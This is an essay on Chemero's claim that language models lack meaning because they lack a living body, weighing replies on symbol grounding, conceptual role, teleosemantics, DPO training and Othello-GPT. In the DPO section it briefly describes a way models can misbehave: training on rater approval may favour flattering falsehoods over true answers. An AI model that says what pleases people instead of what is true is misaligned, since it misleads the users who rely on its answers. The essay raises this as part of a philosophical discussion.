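# Anthony Chemero's embodiment argument and the case for meaning in language models

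## What Chemero claims and what a reply must answer

Large language models (LLMs), such as the one behind ChatGPT, are neural networks trained to predict the next piece of a text. Philosophers and cognitive scientists disagree about whether these models understand the words they produce. Anthony Chemero, a philosopher and cognitive scientist at the University of Cincinnati, holds that they do not, because they lack a living body.

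Chemero's book *Radical Embodied Cognitive Science* (2009) argues that psychology can explain perception and action by treating an animal and its surroundings as one changing system, without supposing that the brain builds representations, or inner stand-ins, of things outside it. The view goes back to his 1999 dissertation, listed in his curriculum vitae as *How to be an Anti-Representationalist* (Chemero, 2025). It makes him hard to answer for anyone who defends LLMs by finding representations of the world inside them, because he doubts that representations explain even human thought.

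### How engineers train a language model

Training begins with text cut into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The network receives a run of tokens and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "she put the kettle on the", a half-trained network might give "stove" a probability of 0.2. If the text continues with "stove", the training program computes a penalty of −log 0.2, or about 1.6, and slightly adjusts each of the network's numerical weights in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. (A probability of 0.9 would have given a penalty of only about 0.1.) The program does this over trillions of tokens, without anyone ever showing the network a kettle.

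This stage is called pre-training. In post-training, which comes later, developers reward answers that people prefer or that a program can check, and this changes the weights again. To produce text, the finished model computes probabilities for the next token, a program picks one of the likely tokens and adds it to the text, and the process repeats.

Language models train on far more text than any child encounters. *Language Learning in LLMs and Babies*, from the Canadian AI institute Amii, puts the amount at more than a trillion words, a thousand times what a typical 13-year-old has experienced. The true ratio is probably larger. A child hears at most a million words a month, on a generous estimate, or 156 million by the thirteenth birthday, and a trillion is about 6,400 times that. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on 15.6 trillion tokens, though a good part of those were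 not ordinary language.

### The 2023 comment

Chemero set out his position in "LLMs differ from human cognition because they are not embodied", a short comment published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in November 2023. He was its only author, although the University of Cincinnati called it co-authored in the press release announcing it, *AI not intelligent like its maker*.

Chemero concedes that if intelligence means the ability to solve hard problems, then computers have been intelligent for years. An impressive test score therefore doesn't answer him, because he is asking about something else.

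Chemero also complains that LLMs often invent things "whole cloth". Their makers call this hallucination, but Chemero prefers "bullshitting", because a model that keeps adding a likely next word neither knows nor cares whether the result is true. Philosophers use the word in the sense Harry Frankfurt gave it in his essay *On Bullshit*, where a bullshitter is indifferent to the truth, whereas a liar keeps track of it in order to hide it. The release also says AI can "lie and BS like its maker", which conflicts with the charge of indifference, because on Frankfurt's account a system that lies must be tracking the truth. Chemero adds that LLMs need much more training than people to learn to write grammatical sentences, and that they do not know what their sentences mean.

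Chemero's explanation is embodiment, by which he means more than having limbs and eyes. According to the University of Cincinnati's account of his reasoning, people care about their own survival and the world they live in because they are living things, always among other people and in a material and cultural setting. LLMs, he argues, "don't give a damn" because they are not in the world in that way.

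These points do not carry equal weight. How often a model makes things up can vary from one model to the next, and people confabulate too. The amount of data LLMs need shows that they learn differently from children, but slower learning can still lead to the same result. The remaining point concerns the body and the caring that comes with it, and its difficult step is from caring to meaning. One can agree that having a life to lose makes people care about things and still ask why a word should need a caring speaker to mean something. Enactivists, who hold that mind arises from the activity of living beings, start their answer from the precariousness of life, the fact that an organism must act or cease to exist.

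Chemero (2026) returned to the theme in the book *Intertwined Creatures*, published by Columbia University Press on 3 March. According to the publisher, the book describes a mind that depends on the body, its surroundings and the people a person interacts with, and argues for seeing the self as social, "especially in the age of AI". Scott Kelso, who studies how brains and bodies coordinate, endorses it as an antidote to AI, "or at least a complement to it". The emphasis on other people makes Chemero's standard harder to meet, because if a self forms only among other selves, a lone robot with a battery to protect would still lack something he thinks human minds need.

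The book also draws on experiments, including an early one from Chemero's own group. In 2010 Dobromir Dotov, Lin Nie and Chemero had people steer an object on a screen with a computer mouse, then made the mouse malfunction. While the mouse worked, the small fluctuations in people's hand movements followed a long-range pattern known as 1/f noise, which some researchers take as a sign that many parts are acting as one system. When the mouse failed, the pattern weakened. The three concluded that a tool is part of the system that does the thinking while it works. Not everyone accepts 1/f noise as a sign of a single system, and Chemero devotes an appendix to the controversy.

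Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist, reviewed the book in *Nature* on 24 August 2026. She and Marek McGann had already cited the 2023 comment in their own paper, discussed below.

### The dictionary and the octopus

Chemero's claim that LLMs do not know what they are saying belongs to an older line of argument. Most of the work defending LLMs addresses earlier versions of that argument, and two thought experiments recur in this work.

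In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how any symbol in a system gets its meaning if the system contains only links from symbols to other symbols. He compared this to learning Chinese from only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where every string of characters is defined by more characters. Someone who already speaks another language might eventually work out the meanings, as scholars have done with ancient scripts, but someone learning a first language this way would only ever get from one string of characters to another.

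Harnad's own solution was that some words, though not all, must connect to the world through the senses and through action. Someone who knows horses and stripes by sight can learn what a zebra is from the description "a horse with stripes", and will recognise one on first seeing it. On this account, a very large part of a vocabulary can come from text alone, provided that it builds on words that are connected to the world in this way. In *Language writ large*, a dialogue with ChatGPT, Harnad (2025) maintains that LLMs have no such words because they completely lack sensorimotor grounding, the link between words and perception or movement. He suggests that part of their apparent depth comes from constraints that language itself shows at very large scale.

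The octopus comes from *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), by the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and exchange telegraph messages through an undersea cable. An extremely clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns and gradually learns to predict B's replies to A. One day it cuts the cable and takes B's place. It manages small talk well. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks about B's experience with it. The octopus doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is, so it can only send the sort of praise that followed earlier news. Bender and Koller think it fails when A finally writes that a bear is attacking and asks what to do with only some sticks to hand.

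They define meaning as the relation between a piece of language and what a speaker intends to communicate with it. Because text contains only the language, they conclude that predicting text "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning". Ellie Pavlick quotes this passage in *Symbols and grounding in large language models*.

The story combines this claim of principle with a prediction about behaviour. The prediction held when Bender and Koller tried the bear message on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and got no usable advice, but a current model gives sensible advice about bears. They can reply that the octopus had only two islanders' chatter to learn from, while an LLM has read many people's accounts of bears, so a good answer shows how much of the world people have written down. That reply is fair, but if more text can always produce good answers, then behaviour is no longer evidence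 for or against the claim of principle, which must rest on the definition alone.

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill locate meaning in the relations between concepts. Their paper appeared in 2022, a year before Chemero's comment, and in it they argued against Bender and Koller. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, who look for meaning in a model's training history, first circulated their paper in April 2023. Neither paper is a reply to Chemero, and each is relevant to only part of his position.

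### Three claims, and what would refute them

Chemero makes three claims in the comment that can be true or false independently: LLMs lack meaning or understanding, they differ from human cognition because nothing matters to them, and they cannot replace a science of human cognition.

A single model with no body whose internal states have intrinsic meaning, which does not depend on a human reader to supply it, would refute the claim about meaning. But Chemero writes that LLMs do not *know* what they say means, and refuting that would take more. A tree's rings carry information about past summers, though the tree understands nothing about the weather. Even after showing that a model's states are about the world, a defender would still have to show that the model understands what they are about.

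Several writers have tried to describe a middle position. *Six misconceptions about large language models* counts both "LLMs think like humans" and "LLMs do not understand anything" as mistakes. It credits current models with functional understanding in bounded domains, meaning that they generalise systematically and reason in several steps, but says they lack a body, continuous learning and a stable inner state. Ilker Yildirim and L. A. Paul speak of "instrumental knowledge", statistical connections that support useful predictions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that other cognitive scientists reject even that much as dangerously misleading. Chemero could accept the facts in all of these descriptions, since he grants at the start that the models can solve problems. But he would dispute the word "understanding", so a reply has to justify using it.

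The philosopher David Chalmers (2023), in *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?*, points out that a system without senses might still reason about mathematics or about its own existence. If so, a lack of senses would at most deprive an LLM of some meanings, perhaps that of "coconut" but not that of "seven".

The claim about caring is harder to attack, and most arguments about meaning don't address it. A critic could try to show that something does matter to a model, such as post-training rewards. But these rewards are numbers that a program uses to adjust the model's weights, and it is not obvious that the model gains or loses anything by them. More promisingly, a critic could accept that LLMs care about nothing but deny that caring has the role Chemero gives it. It would support this reply if people and models formed much the same concepts even though only the people had anything at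 stake.

Putting an LLM into a robot would not settle the matter. *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (2024) cites Chemero for the point that ChatGPT has no sensors to register its surroundings and no motors to change them, but engineers can supply both. SayCan, for example, is a Google system in which an LLM helps a robot choose its next action. Murray Shanahan observes in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) that its language model still learned from text alone and never by talking with others in a shared world. Chemero himself requires a *living* body. A robot that fetches a sponge has sensors and an arm, but it has no life to maintain, and its continued existence does not depend on whether it fetches the sponge or drops it.

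Of Chemero's claims, the one about science is the most widely shared by other researchers. In *Large Models of What?* (2024), Birhane and McGann compare LLMs with aircraft. Aeronautical engineers do not set out to explain birds, so their methods differ from a zoologist's. LLM engineers likewise aim at language-like performance, they argue, so their success has little bearing on how people talk to one another. Iris van Rooij and Olivia Guest go further and call current AI systems "decoys", because a psychologist who uses them as substitutes for people may mistake performance on a task for evidence of human-like thinking. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) adds that trivial changes in the wording of a prompt, which would not matter to a person, can change a model's answer.

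To refute this claim, someone would have to build from LLMs a theory that covers everything Chemero thinks a science of cognition must study, including how people move, grow up and deal with one another. Nobody has done so. But the claim is only that LLMs cannot replace every theory of cognition, and someone who thinks that LLMs understand every word they produce could agree. Psychologists might still learn something from LLMs, such as which parts of grammar a learner can pick up from exposure alone. The comparison with aircraft gives some reason to think they can, since the same physics of lift applies to the wings of birds and aircraft, and biologists use wind tunnels to study bird flight.

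## Meaning from the relations between concepts

If a word gets its meaning from the thing it stands for, its referent, then a system trained only on text has no meanings, because it has had no contact with referents. In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) deny that words get their meaning this way. Piantadosi is a psychologist at Berkeley, and Hill was at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, when they wrote the paper.

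### Stamps and perpetual motion

One argument for meaning in language models starts with words and phrases that people understand even though they don't refer to any object. Nobody can point to justice or wit. "Perpetual motion machine" cannot have a referent, because physics forbids such machines, yet people understand the phrase well enough to explain why nobody will ever build one. Even when a phrase has a referent, its meaning is different from the referent. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both name Venus, but people once used the two names without knowing that they referred to the same planet.

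Their main example is the postage stamp. Everyone can picture one, but a country could issue stamps of clear glass, or stamps bigger than a house for very large parcels, and intelligent ants might use a dab of pheromone. Nobody has thought through all these possibilities in advance, but people would still recognise the new objects as stamps because they know a stamp is something a sender pays for and attaches to a letter so that the post will deliver it. The concept depends on its links to payment, letters and delivery, and it changes when they change. For example, when credit cards became a form of payment, people knew at once that they could buy stamps with them.

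Philosophers call a concept's place in such a network its conceptual role, which shows in the inferences people draw with the concept and how they use it. Piantadosi and Hill borrow an example from the philosopher Ned Block, the equation *f = ma*. It states how force, mass and acceleration depend on one another but does not quite define any of them, and most people who use it could not say what mass ultimately is. In this theory, reference is one optional aspect of a concept's role, important for some words but not others.

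Harnad could accept nearly all of this. His zebra example already showed how a word can get its meaning from other words, and "perpetual motion machine" might get its meaning from "motion" and "machine" in the same way. So the examples show that a word doesn't need a referent of its own. But a model trained only on text has no referents for any of its words, and the examples don't show that a whole vocabulary can have meaning under those conditions.

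The theory does have a consequence for what counts as evidence. If meaning lies in the relations among a system's internal states, nobody can rule it out by pointing to the training data or to the training objective. "It only predicts the next word" describes the objective and leaves open what the network built in order to meet it. One has to examine the states. (This is inconvenient for enthusiasts too, since a fluent answer doesn't reveal what produced it.)

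Piantadosi and Hill concede that experience of agency, and of a perceptual environment like a human's, may lead to the richest and most human-like understanding in machines. But they think such experience would enrich meanings that are already there, as chemistry enriched the concept of water. The word "water" meant something before anyone knew that water is H₂O. Chemero would have to reject the comparison, because he thinks LLMs lack the basis of meaning rather than a further layer of it.

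### Why text might be enough

Even if meaning is conceptual role, a model might be unable to learn the roles from text. Piantadosi and Hill are optimistic because human concepts produced the text. Astronomers could work out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon because gravity caused those movements, and a learner might likewise work back from sentences to the concepts that produced them.

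They describe text as a low-dimensional projection of the ways people use concepts, and they use a result from physics to argue that such a projection can preserve a good deal of structure. Suppose it takes three numbers to describe the state of a system, but an observer can record only one of them. The observer plots each reading against the two before it. In 1980, Norman Packard and colleagues showed that for many systems the resulting path has the same overall shape as the path of the full state, though stretched and bent.

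This is only an analogy when applied to language. The mathematics concerns one system following fixed laws, while a web corpus mixes the writing of millions of people with different purposes. Piantadosi and Hill claim only that some properties of meaning could plausibly survive the projection, and that intuition is a poor guide to which ones. They regard the rest as an empirical matter.

### Colours and compass points

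Colour is a convenient test because vision scientists have a map, called CIELAB, of how similar colours look to people. It gives each colour three coordinates (lightness, red to green, blue to yellow), and the distance between two colours roughly matches how different they look. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021), Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues compared this map with the internal states of BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, three early models trained on text alone. They put 18 common English colour words into hundreds of template sentences of the form "the skirt is red" and recorded the vectors (lists of numbers) that the models used to represent the colour words.

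One test checked whether colours that are close on the map are also close in the model. The rank correlation in the best layer was 0.24 for BERT and 0.23 for ELECTRA. A correlation of 0.24 means that the model and the map put two pairs of colours in the same order of similarity roughly 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But fastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, also reached 0.23.

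The other test produced more impressive results. Abdou and colleagues fitted a linear map from the models' vectors to the coordinates of 330 colour chips. They scored it by the share of variance it explained, minus the share it explained when they shuffled the chips. The best model scored 0.78, while baselines built from simple statistics about neighbouring words scored 0.70 to 0.72. All of these scores are probably inflated, because the researchers made each chip's vector by averaging the vectors of the names that 51 people had given it. A chip that 30 people called blue and 21 called green therefore lands between "blue" and "green", whatever those two vectors are. Even arbitrary vectors would carry some information about what people saw, and shuffling the chips doesn't correct for that.

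Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested whether a model could apply its words to a new world after a few examples. They wrote small grids of zeros containing a single 1 and labelled each grid by the position of the 1, so that a 1 in the top right corner was "northeast". A prompt might contain labelled grids for north, east and northeast, followed by an unlabelled grid whose correct label was "south" or "west". For colours, they paired RGB codes with colour names. They did not update the model's weights.

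A model might have seen such grids and codes in its training data, so Patel and Pavlick also tried worlds in which they had rotated every label by the same angle, or swapped left with right. Someone lost in the woods whose companion points east and calls it north will infer that south is to the west, and a model that uses the relations between the words should adapt in the same way. In a third version they assigned labels at random, which destroys the relations. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, gave these shares of correct first answers for words that were absent from the prompt:

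| | True labels | Rotated or swapped | Random labels | Guessing among the right kind of word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, right, up, down, top, bottom | 28% | 27% | 13% | 16% |
| Compass directions | 30% | 29% | 8% | 13% |
| Colours | 23% | 21% | 11% | under 1% |

Smaller GPT-2 models did no better than guessing on directions. The telling comparison is between the first two columns. GPT-3 did about as well in a rotated world as in the real one, so it was not repeating memorised labels. The colour scores are the least secure, because the scoring accepted "red" for "deep Tuscan red" and the prompts always included the basic colours. (The running text also says GPT-3 scored over 40% on colours, which doesn't match the table of results.)

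Piantadosi and Hill cite both studies as signs that text-trained models already have the right relations. It would be safer to say "some of the right relations", and newer work on colour also supports this weaker claim. *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026) reports that other researchers have since found related results in other language models. But Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026), in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, found only a weak match with CIELAB in six open models of 2 to 9 billion parameters. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, English descriptions containing a basic colour word, such as "bright red", peaked between 0.31 and 0.41. Other descriptions, such as "dull teal", peaked at 0.10 or below. For descriptions with basic colour words, the match peaked in the first layer or two, before the network had done much with the phrase,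 and then faded towards the output.

Yet a simple classifier reading the sixth layer of one of these models, Mistral-7B, could tell warm colours from cool ones 96.7% of the time. The two results are compatible because a classifier needs only one usable direction among thousands of dimensions, while the CIELAB comparison tests whether the whole layout of similarities matches. Loyola and colleagues conclude that the models learn how languages name colours, not how colours look. The models they tested date from 2023 and 2024 and are far smaller than the best current ones, so the result may not hold for newer models. *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025) adds that, in one comparison of word ratings, LLM ratings matched human ratings best on features unrelated to sensing or movement.

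### Relabelling the compass

Piantadosi and Hill make a stronger claim in passing, that "possessing the appropriate relationships allows you to determine the reference". This fails in a small example. The words north, east, south and west are placed in that order around the corners of a square, and a learner knows only which words are neighbours and which are opposites. Of the 24 ways to place the words on the corners, eight fit everything the learner knows. These are the four rotations of the square, including its original position, and the four rotations of its mirror image.

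The relations therefore exclude 16 arrangements but can't decide among the other eight. If a guide points and says "that way is north", two are left, one with east on the right and one with east on the left. If the guide then points out east, only one is left. (Pointing out south instead would add nothing, since the learner already knows that it is opposite north.)

Piantadosi and Hill can accept this because they treat reference as optional. But it has the odd result that a learner who has north and south swapped has exactly the same network of concepts as everyone else, yet walks in the wrong direction. Piantadosi and Hill could avoid this by including perception and movement in conceptual role, but then a model trained on text would have only part of that role.

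A few anchors can settle many other meanings, though. Patel and Pavlick's prompts gave north and east, which determine the other directions, so a perfect reasoner would have scored 100% where GPT-3 scored 30%. Most of a vocabulary is also less regular than a square. Piantadosi and Hill cite work by Guillaume Lample and colleagues, who aligned the word vectors of two languages and translated between them without a dictionary. That can work only if the two sets of vectors have irregular shapes that fit together in essentially one way. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, takes such results as evidence that LLMs have at least "weak" referential semantics. He calls it weak because the match is with another representation of the world, not with the world itself.

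In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman raised an objection that applies to any such argument from shared structure. Given enough objects, one can always define relations among them that fit any pattern, so we learn almost nothing from a match in structure. Søgaard replies that the relations inside an LLM can't be chosen freely, because they are set by a fixed measure of distance between vectors. This makes a match much less trivial, but it doesn't remove the ambiguity in the compass example, where the relations were also fixed from the start and eight arrangements still fitted. Removing that ambiguity requires a connection between at least a few words and the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière, in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), look for this referential grounding in how a model was trained.

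### Use without a user

Durt, Froese and Fuchs write from the embodied side in *Large Language Models and the Patterns of Human Language Use*. Like Piantadosi and Hill, they think that meaning comes from use and that a large body of text reflects part of that use. But they think this explains why LLMs can write sensibly without understanding anything. Human language is so full of set phrases and clichés that a machine can recombine them into something that makes sense to a reader. When they asked GPT-3 whether it had had any strange experiences during the Covid pandemic, it described feeling more anxious and having intrusive thoughts about the virus. They compare language to a glove that living hands have shaped, and an LLM to an "electronically controlled but otherwise empty glove".

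This is convincing for reports of feelings, since GPT-3 did not live through the pandemic. It is less convincing for "stamp". Suppose a model has captured the word's use well enough to handle glass stamps and pheromone stamps correctly. Piantadosi and Hill can say that this is what it is to have the concept's role, and that Durt and colleagues are describing the same fact less favorably. Durt and colleagues can answer that using the word also involves buying stamps and posting letters. I think that is right, and Piantadosi and Hill more or less grant it, but the two sides still disagree about whether the part of the role that shows up in writing deserves to be called meaning.

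Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, object that words mean something only when the speaker or writer has the right intentions. Suppose Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Most people would judge that she said something false, although the sentence is true if "bat" means a cricket bat, so her intention must have determined what the word meant. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that an LLM has no such intentions, and that its sentences seem meaningful only because readers supply the meaning.

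Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject the appeal to conceptual role, even for a word like "and", which refers to nothing. A circuit whose lamp lights only when both switches are on has the same truth table as "and", but its output doesn't mean anything. If someone reads "off" as true and "on" as false, the same circuit computes "or", which is the compass problem again. They conclude that "and" expresses conjunction only when it joins things that already have content, and that an LLM's outputs have none.

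That last step relies on their earlier argument about intentions, which the appeal to conceptual role was meant to answer. Piantadosi and Hill can also reply that one circuit is a very small system, whereas "and" in an LLM is linked to thousands of other words, and those links leave far fewer possible readings. They would still need an argument that only one reading is possible.

The two sides disagree less about intentions than they seem to. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept implicit intentions as well as conscious plans, and a speaker has an implicit intention when a thought with the right content explains the words. Piantadosi and Hill say that LLMs have intentions in much the same sense, because structured internal states cause their outputs. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that an LLM encodes "bat" as the same vector whether the word means the animal or the cricket bat. This is true only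 at the input. Later layers adjust the vector to the surrounding words, so "bat" has different vectors in a sentence about caves and a sentence about cricket. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that training rewards only the prediction of tokens, so any intentions an LLM had would be about tokens. But this infers what the states mean from the training objective, and Piantadosi and Hill's theory rules out that inference.

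### Thinking without senses

In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) argues that a system without senses could reason. He imagines a "pure thinker" that has never been able to sense anything but proves that there are infinitely many primes. The idea seems coherent to him, and he finds no good theory of thought that rules it out. The thinker could also think about causes, and about what might be producing its thoughts. It could not fully grasp "red" or "loud", and perhaps not "dancing". If it could exchange text with others, it could also think about Barack Obama, because the name would reach it through a chain of speakers that leads back to him.

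Chalmers finds the view that all thinking partly consists in bodily processes much less plausible than the view that some thinking does. Someone who holds the stronger view will probably deny that the imagined being is thinking, and Chalmers admits that his arguments are far from conclusive. He rebuts only the argument that LLMs cannot think because they lack senses, and doesn't claim that they do think. He explicitly leaves aside the argument that thought requires biology, which is much closer to Chemero's own.

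## Meaning from a model's training history

A learner who knows only how the four compass words are related cannot tell which of eight arrangements is right. Coelho Mollo and Millière think a model's training history can settle such questions. People who wrote "north" were usually responding to where things lay, and their writing shaped the model's internal state for the word. If the right kind of training produced that state, the state is about north, and a model that gave directions as though north were south would be making a mistake.

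The final version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* appeared in *Philosophy and the Mind Sciences* on 27 February 2026. Its title adapts Harnad's symbol grounding problem to LLMs, which compute with vectors. In it, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some internal states of some LLMs have intrinsic meaning. They do not claim that LLMs understand anything, have minds or are conscious. They point out that certain nerve cells in the visual cortex represent edges without knowing what an edge is. So Chemero could accept their whole argument and still hold that LLMs do not know what they are saying.

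### Five kinds of grounding

Researchers use the word "grounding" for at least five different relations. Applied to the word "dog", or to a model's internal state for it, they are:

| Kind of grounding | What it connects "dog" to |
|---|---|
| Referential | Dogs |
| Sensorimotor | The system's own representations of how dogs look, sound and feel |
| Relational | Other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
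| Communicative | What the other person in a conversation means by "dog" |
| Epistemic | Facts about dogs in a database |

Only referential grounding connects the word "dog" to actual dogs. A database entry about dogs is more text, and what another speaker means by "dog" depends on that speaker's thoughts already being about dogs. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that sensorimotor grounding, which was Harnad's solution, also fails to make the connection. Linking the word to a stored image doesn't explain what makes the image an image of dogs. If the explanation is that the image resembles dogs, then the resemblance provides the connection to the world, not the link between word and image. They make an exception for words like "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in the inferences they allow.

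### What makes a state about something

Their account of referential grounding comes from teleosemantics, a family of theories that explain a state's meaning by what the state is for. The account sets two conditions.

The state must carry information about something in the world, as smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it. This condition is easy to meet, since every effect carries information about its cause. It also doesn't allow for error, since smoke can't be wrong about fire in the way a belief can be wrong about its subject.

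The other condition is that selection must have kept the state because it carried that information. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only the pumping kept animals alive, so pumping is their function. Similarly, evolution kept edge-detecting cells because animals that could find edges did better. When an optical illusion makes such a cell fire where there is no edge, the cell fails to perform its function, and this failure makes the firing a misrepresentation. Learning can also do the selecting, which is how this account can apply to LLMs.

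Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can still think about it because they have read or heard about it, through a chain that leads back to physicists who handled it. Coelho Mollo and Millière regard an LLM trained on text, which has never been in direct contact with anything the text describes, as one more link in a chain of this kind. They argue that the model's states came to be about uranium because of people, but that this doesn't mean a person has to read the meaning in afterwards. In a summary of *The Vector Grounding Problem* for the Brains Blog, they concede that an LLM's complete dependence on such chains sets it apart from living things. A person who learns about uranium from a book, for example, has handled other metals.

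The selection condition has a strange consequence for an untrained network that happens to start with exactly the same weights as a finished LLM. The network would produce the same sentences, but Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that its states would be about nothing, because nothing selected them. Even a little further training would begin to give those states functions. Piantadosi and Hill would have to say that the two networks have the same concepts, since their internal relations are identical. Many people will prefer that conclusion, but it is hard to say what would make the accidental network's false sentences errors rather than just more output.

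### Rewarding the true answer

Predicting the next token sets a standard of success that concerns only text. Post-training can add another standard. In a common method called direct preference optimisation (DPO), a person compares two answers and marks the better one, and a program adjusts the model to favour it. For example, a rater might prefer "Canberra" to "Sydney" as the answer to "What is the capital of Australia?"

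The program keeps a frozen copy of the model as it was at the start. For each answer it divides the probability that the current model gives by the probability that the frozen copy gives, and takes the logarithm. Call the results *r*(Canberra) and *r*(Sydney). The penalty, or loss, is

loss = −log σ(β × [*r*(Canberra) − *r*(Sydney)]), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*x*)

The scale factor β sets how strongly the loss responds to a departure from the frozen copy, and here it is 1. Before training, both log-ratios are 0, so their difference is 0, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. If training moves the log-ratios to +1 for "Canberra" and −1 for "Sydney", their difference is 2, σ(2) is 0.881 and the loss falls to 0.127. A log-ratio of +1 means that an answer has become about 2.7 times as likely. For example, "Canberra" might have gone from a probability of 0.20 to 0.54, and "Sydney" from 0.30 to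 0.11.

To lower the loss over many thousands of such questions, training has to strengthen internal states that help to tell true answers from false ones. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that these states thereby acquire the function of carrying information about the world, because answering correctly depends on facts such as which city is the capital. A state can have this function even if it sometimes fails to track the facts, and hallucinations would be failures of this sort.

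The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objected in 2024 that fine-tuning is a "relatively marginal procedure". Models are already impressive after pre-training, so it would be odd if fine-tuning were what gave them meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive and having meaning are separate matters, since simple animals have meaningful internal states but do nothing very impressive with them.

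That reply seems right, but it leaves a puzzle, because the model's state for Canberra must have formed mostly during pre-training, and DPO only adjusts how the model uses it. In biology, an old trait can take on a new function. Feathers probably evolved for warmth or display before selection kept them for flight. But the new function extends only as far as the new selection did, and Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that fine-tuning for accuracy grounds a model only in the subjects the fine-tuning covered. So a model could mean something by "Canberra" without meaning anything by the name of a village that no rater ever checked.

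A more serious worry is that the formula has no term for truth. If the rater had marked "Sydney" as the better answer, the same program would have pushed the model towards "Sydney", and the log-ratios above would have given a loss of 2.127. Coelho Mollo and Millière avoid the problem in their example by imagining judges who rank answers by accuracy alone. Real raters make mistakes and also like answers that are confident or agree with them, so perhaps training selects states for winning approval.

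This problem is familiar in teleosemantics. A frog snaps at flies, but also at small dark pellets, so philosophers have argued for decades about whether its visual cells represent flies or small dark moving things. Coelho Mollo and Millière consider such worries misguided, because they think a theory of content only has to help explain what a system does. But the difference between truth and approval does affect what a chatbot does, because a flattering falsehood earns approval.

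The answer probably depends on how the developers collected their data. If the raters looked up the capital of Australia, the "Canberra" answer won because Canberra is the capital, and that fact helps explain why the model's states survived. If the raters guessed, only their opinion helps explain it. Rewards that come from a checking program make the case stronger, since code either passes its tests or doesn't, whatever anyone thinks of it. In their summary, Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that the contents of an LLM's states may be partly "alien", because the model tracks features of the world that matter for reward and need not divide things up as people do. One such content might be something like "what a careful reader would let pass".

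Chemero's charge of bullshitting fits a model that has only been pre-trained. But if post-training has selected states for tracking the facts, the truth does affect what the model produces. Chemero can still say that the model doesn't care about the truth, because a system can get things wrong without caring, as an edge detector does. And if training selected for raters' approval, "bullshitting" fits rather well, since someone who says whatever will please an audience is close to Frankfurt's bullshitter.

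### The board inside Othello-GPT

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that pre-training alone can sometimes be enough. The network's immediate task is to predict the next token, but an internal state can help with that by performing another task, such as working out what situation the text describes. Because each situation can be described in many ways, a network with limited capacity will often predict better by doing this than by memorising sentences.

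Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Li's team wanted to know whether a network that only predicts sequences would form a model of whatever produces them, as The Gradient's *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* explains.

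The network received only lists of moves, without the rules or a picture of the board. The moves were written in a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square that is empty at the start. The network had eight layers and worked with vectors of 512 numbers, according to *Large language models learn to represent the world*. Li and colleagues used two sets of training data: about 140,000 games between strong players, and a much larger set in which a program picked every move at random from the legal ones. Memorising games would not have helped the network much, because there are more than 24 million legal ways to play just the first ten moves. After training on the random games, it chose an illegal move only about once in 10,000 tries.

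Li and colleagues then trained small classifiers, called probes, to read the state of each square from the network's internal vectors, and the probes succeeded. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that a very simple probe was enough if it classified discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. Each square had directions in the network's vector space for "mine", "yours" and "empty".

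A probe can find information that a network never uses, so the researchers also changed the internal board and checked whether the network's predicted moves changed. Suppose Black opens at D3 (column D, row 3). White can then play C3, C5 or E3. If the disc on D5 were White's, White could play C3, D2, E3 or F3. So if the network's predictions depend on its internal board, flipping D5 there should make it drop C5 and add D2 and F3, even though the input moves are the same. When Nanda and colleagues flipped discs this way, the network's predictions shifted to fit the altered board.

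On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, these states meet both conditions. They carry information about the board, and training kept them because that information improved the predictions. The two philosophers admit that games are a special case, with a few kinds of piece and strict rules, and they expect pre-training to ground states only in limited areas. They also think a few worked examples in a prompt may temporarily give some states such a function without changing the weights, and give Patel and Pavlick's colour prompts as an example.

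Othello is also special in a more important way, because the list of moves completely determines the position on the board. The network could therefore work out everything about the board from its input. In the random games, the board existed only in a program that kept track of it. The experiments refute the idea that such a network learns only which tokens tend to follow which, but they are weaker evidence that it represents anything beyond text. Facts about the weather are different from facts about the Othello board. A diary can settle whether it rained in Cincinnati last Tuesday only if the person who kept it looked outside.

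### Borrowed contact with the world

Harnad thinks Coelho Mollo and Millière have missed the point. He still holds, as he did with the zebra and the dictionary, that descriptions help only someone who has already connected enough words to the world through the senses. He considers uranium a bad example because the people who read about it have spent a lifetime handling other things.

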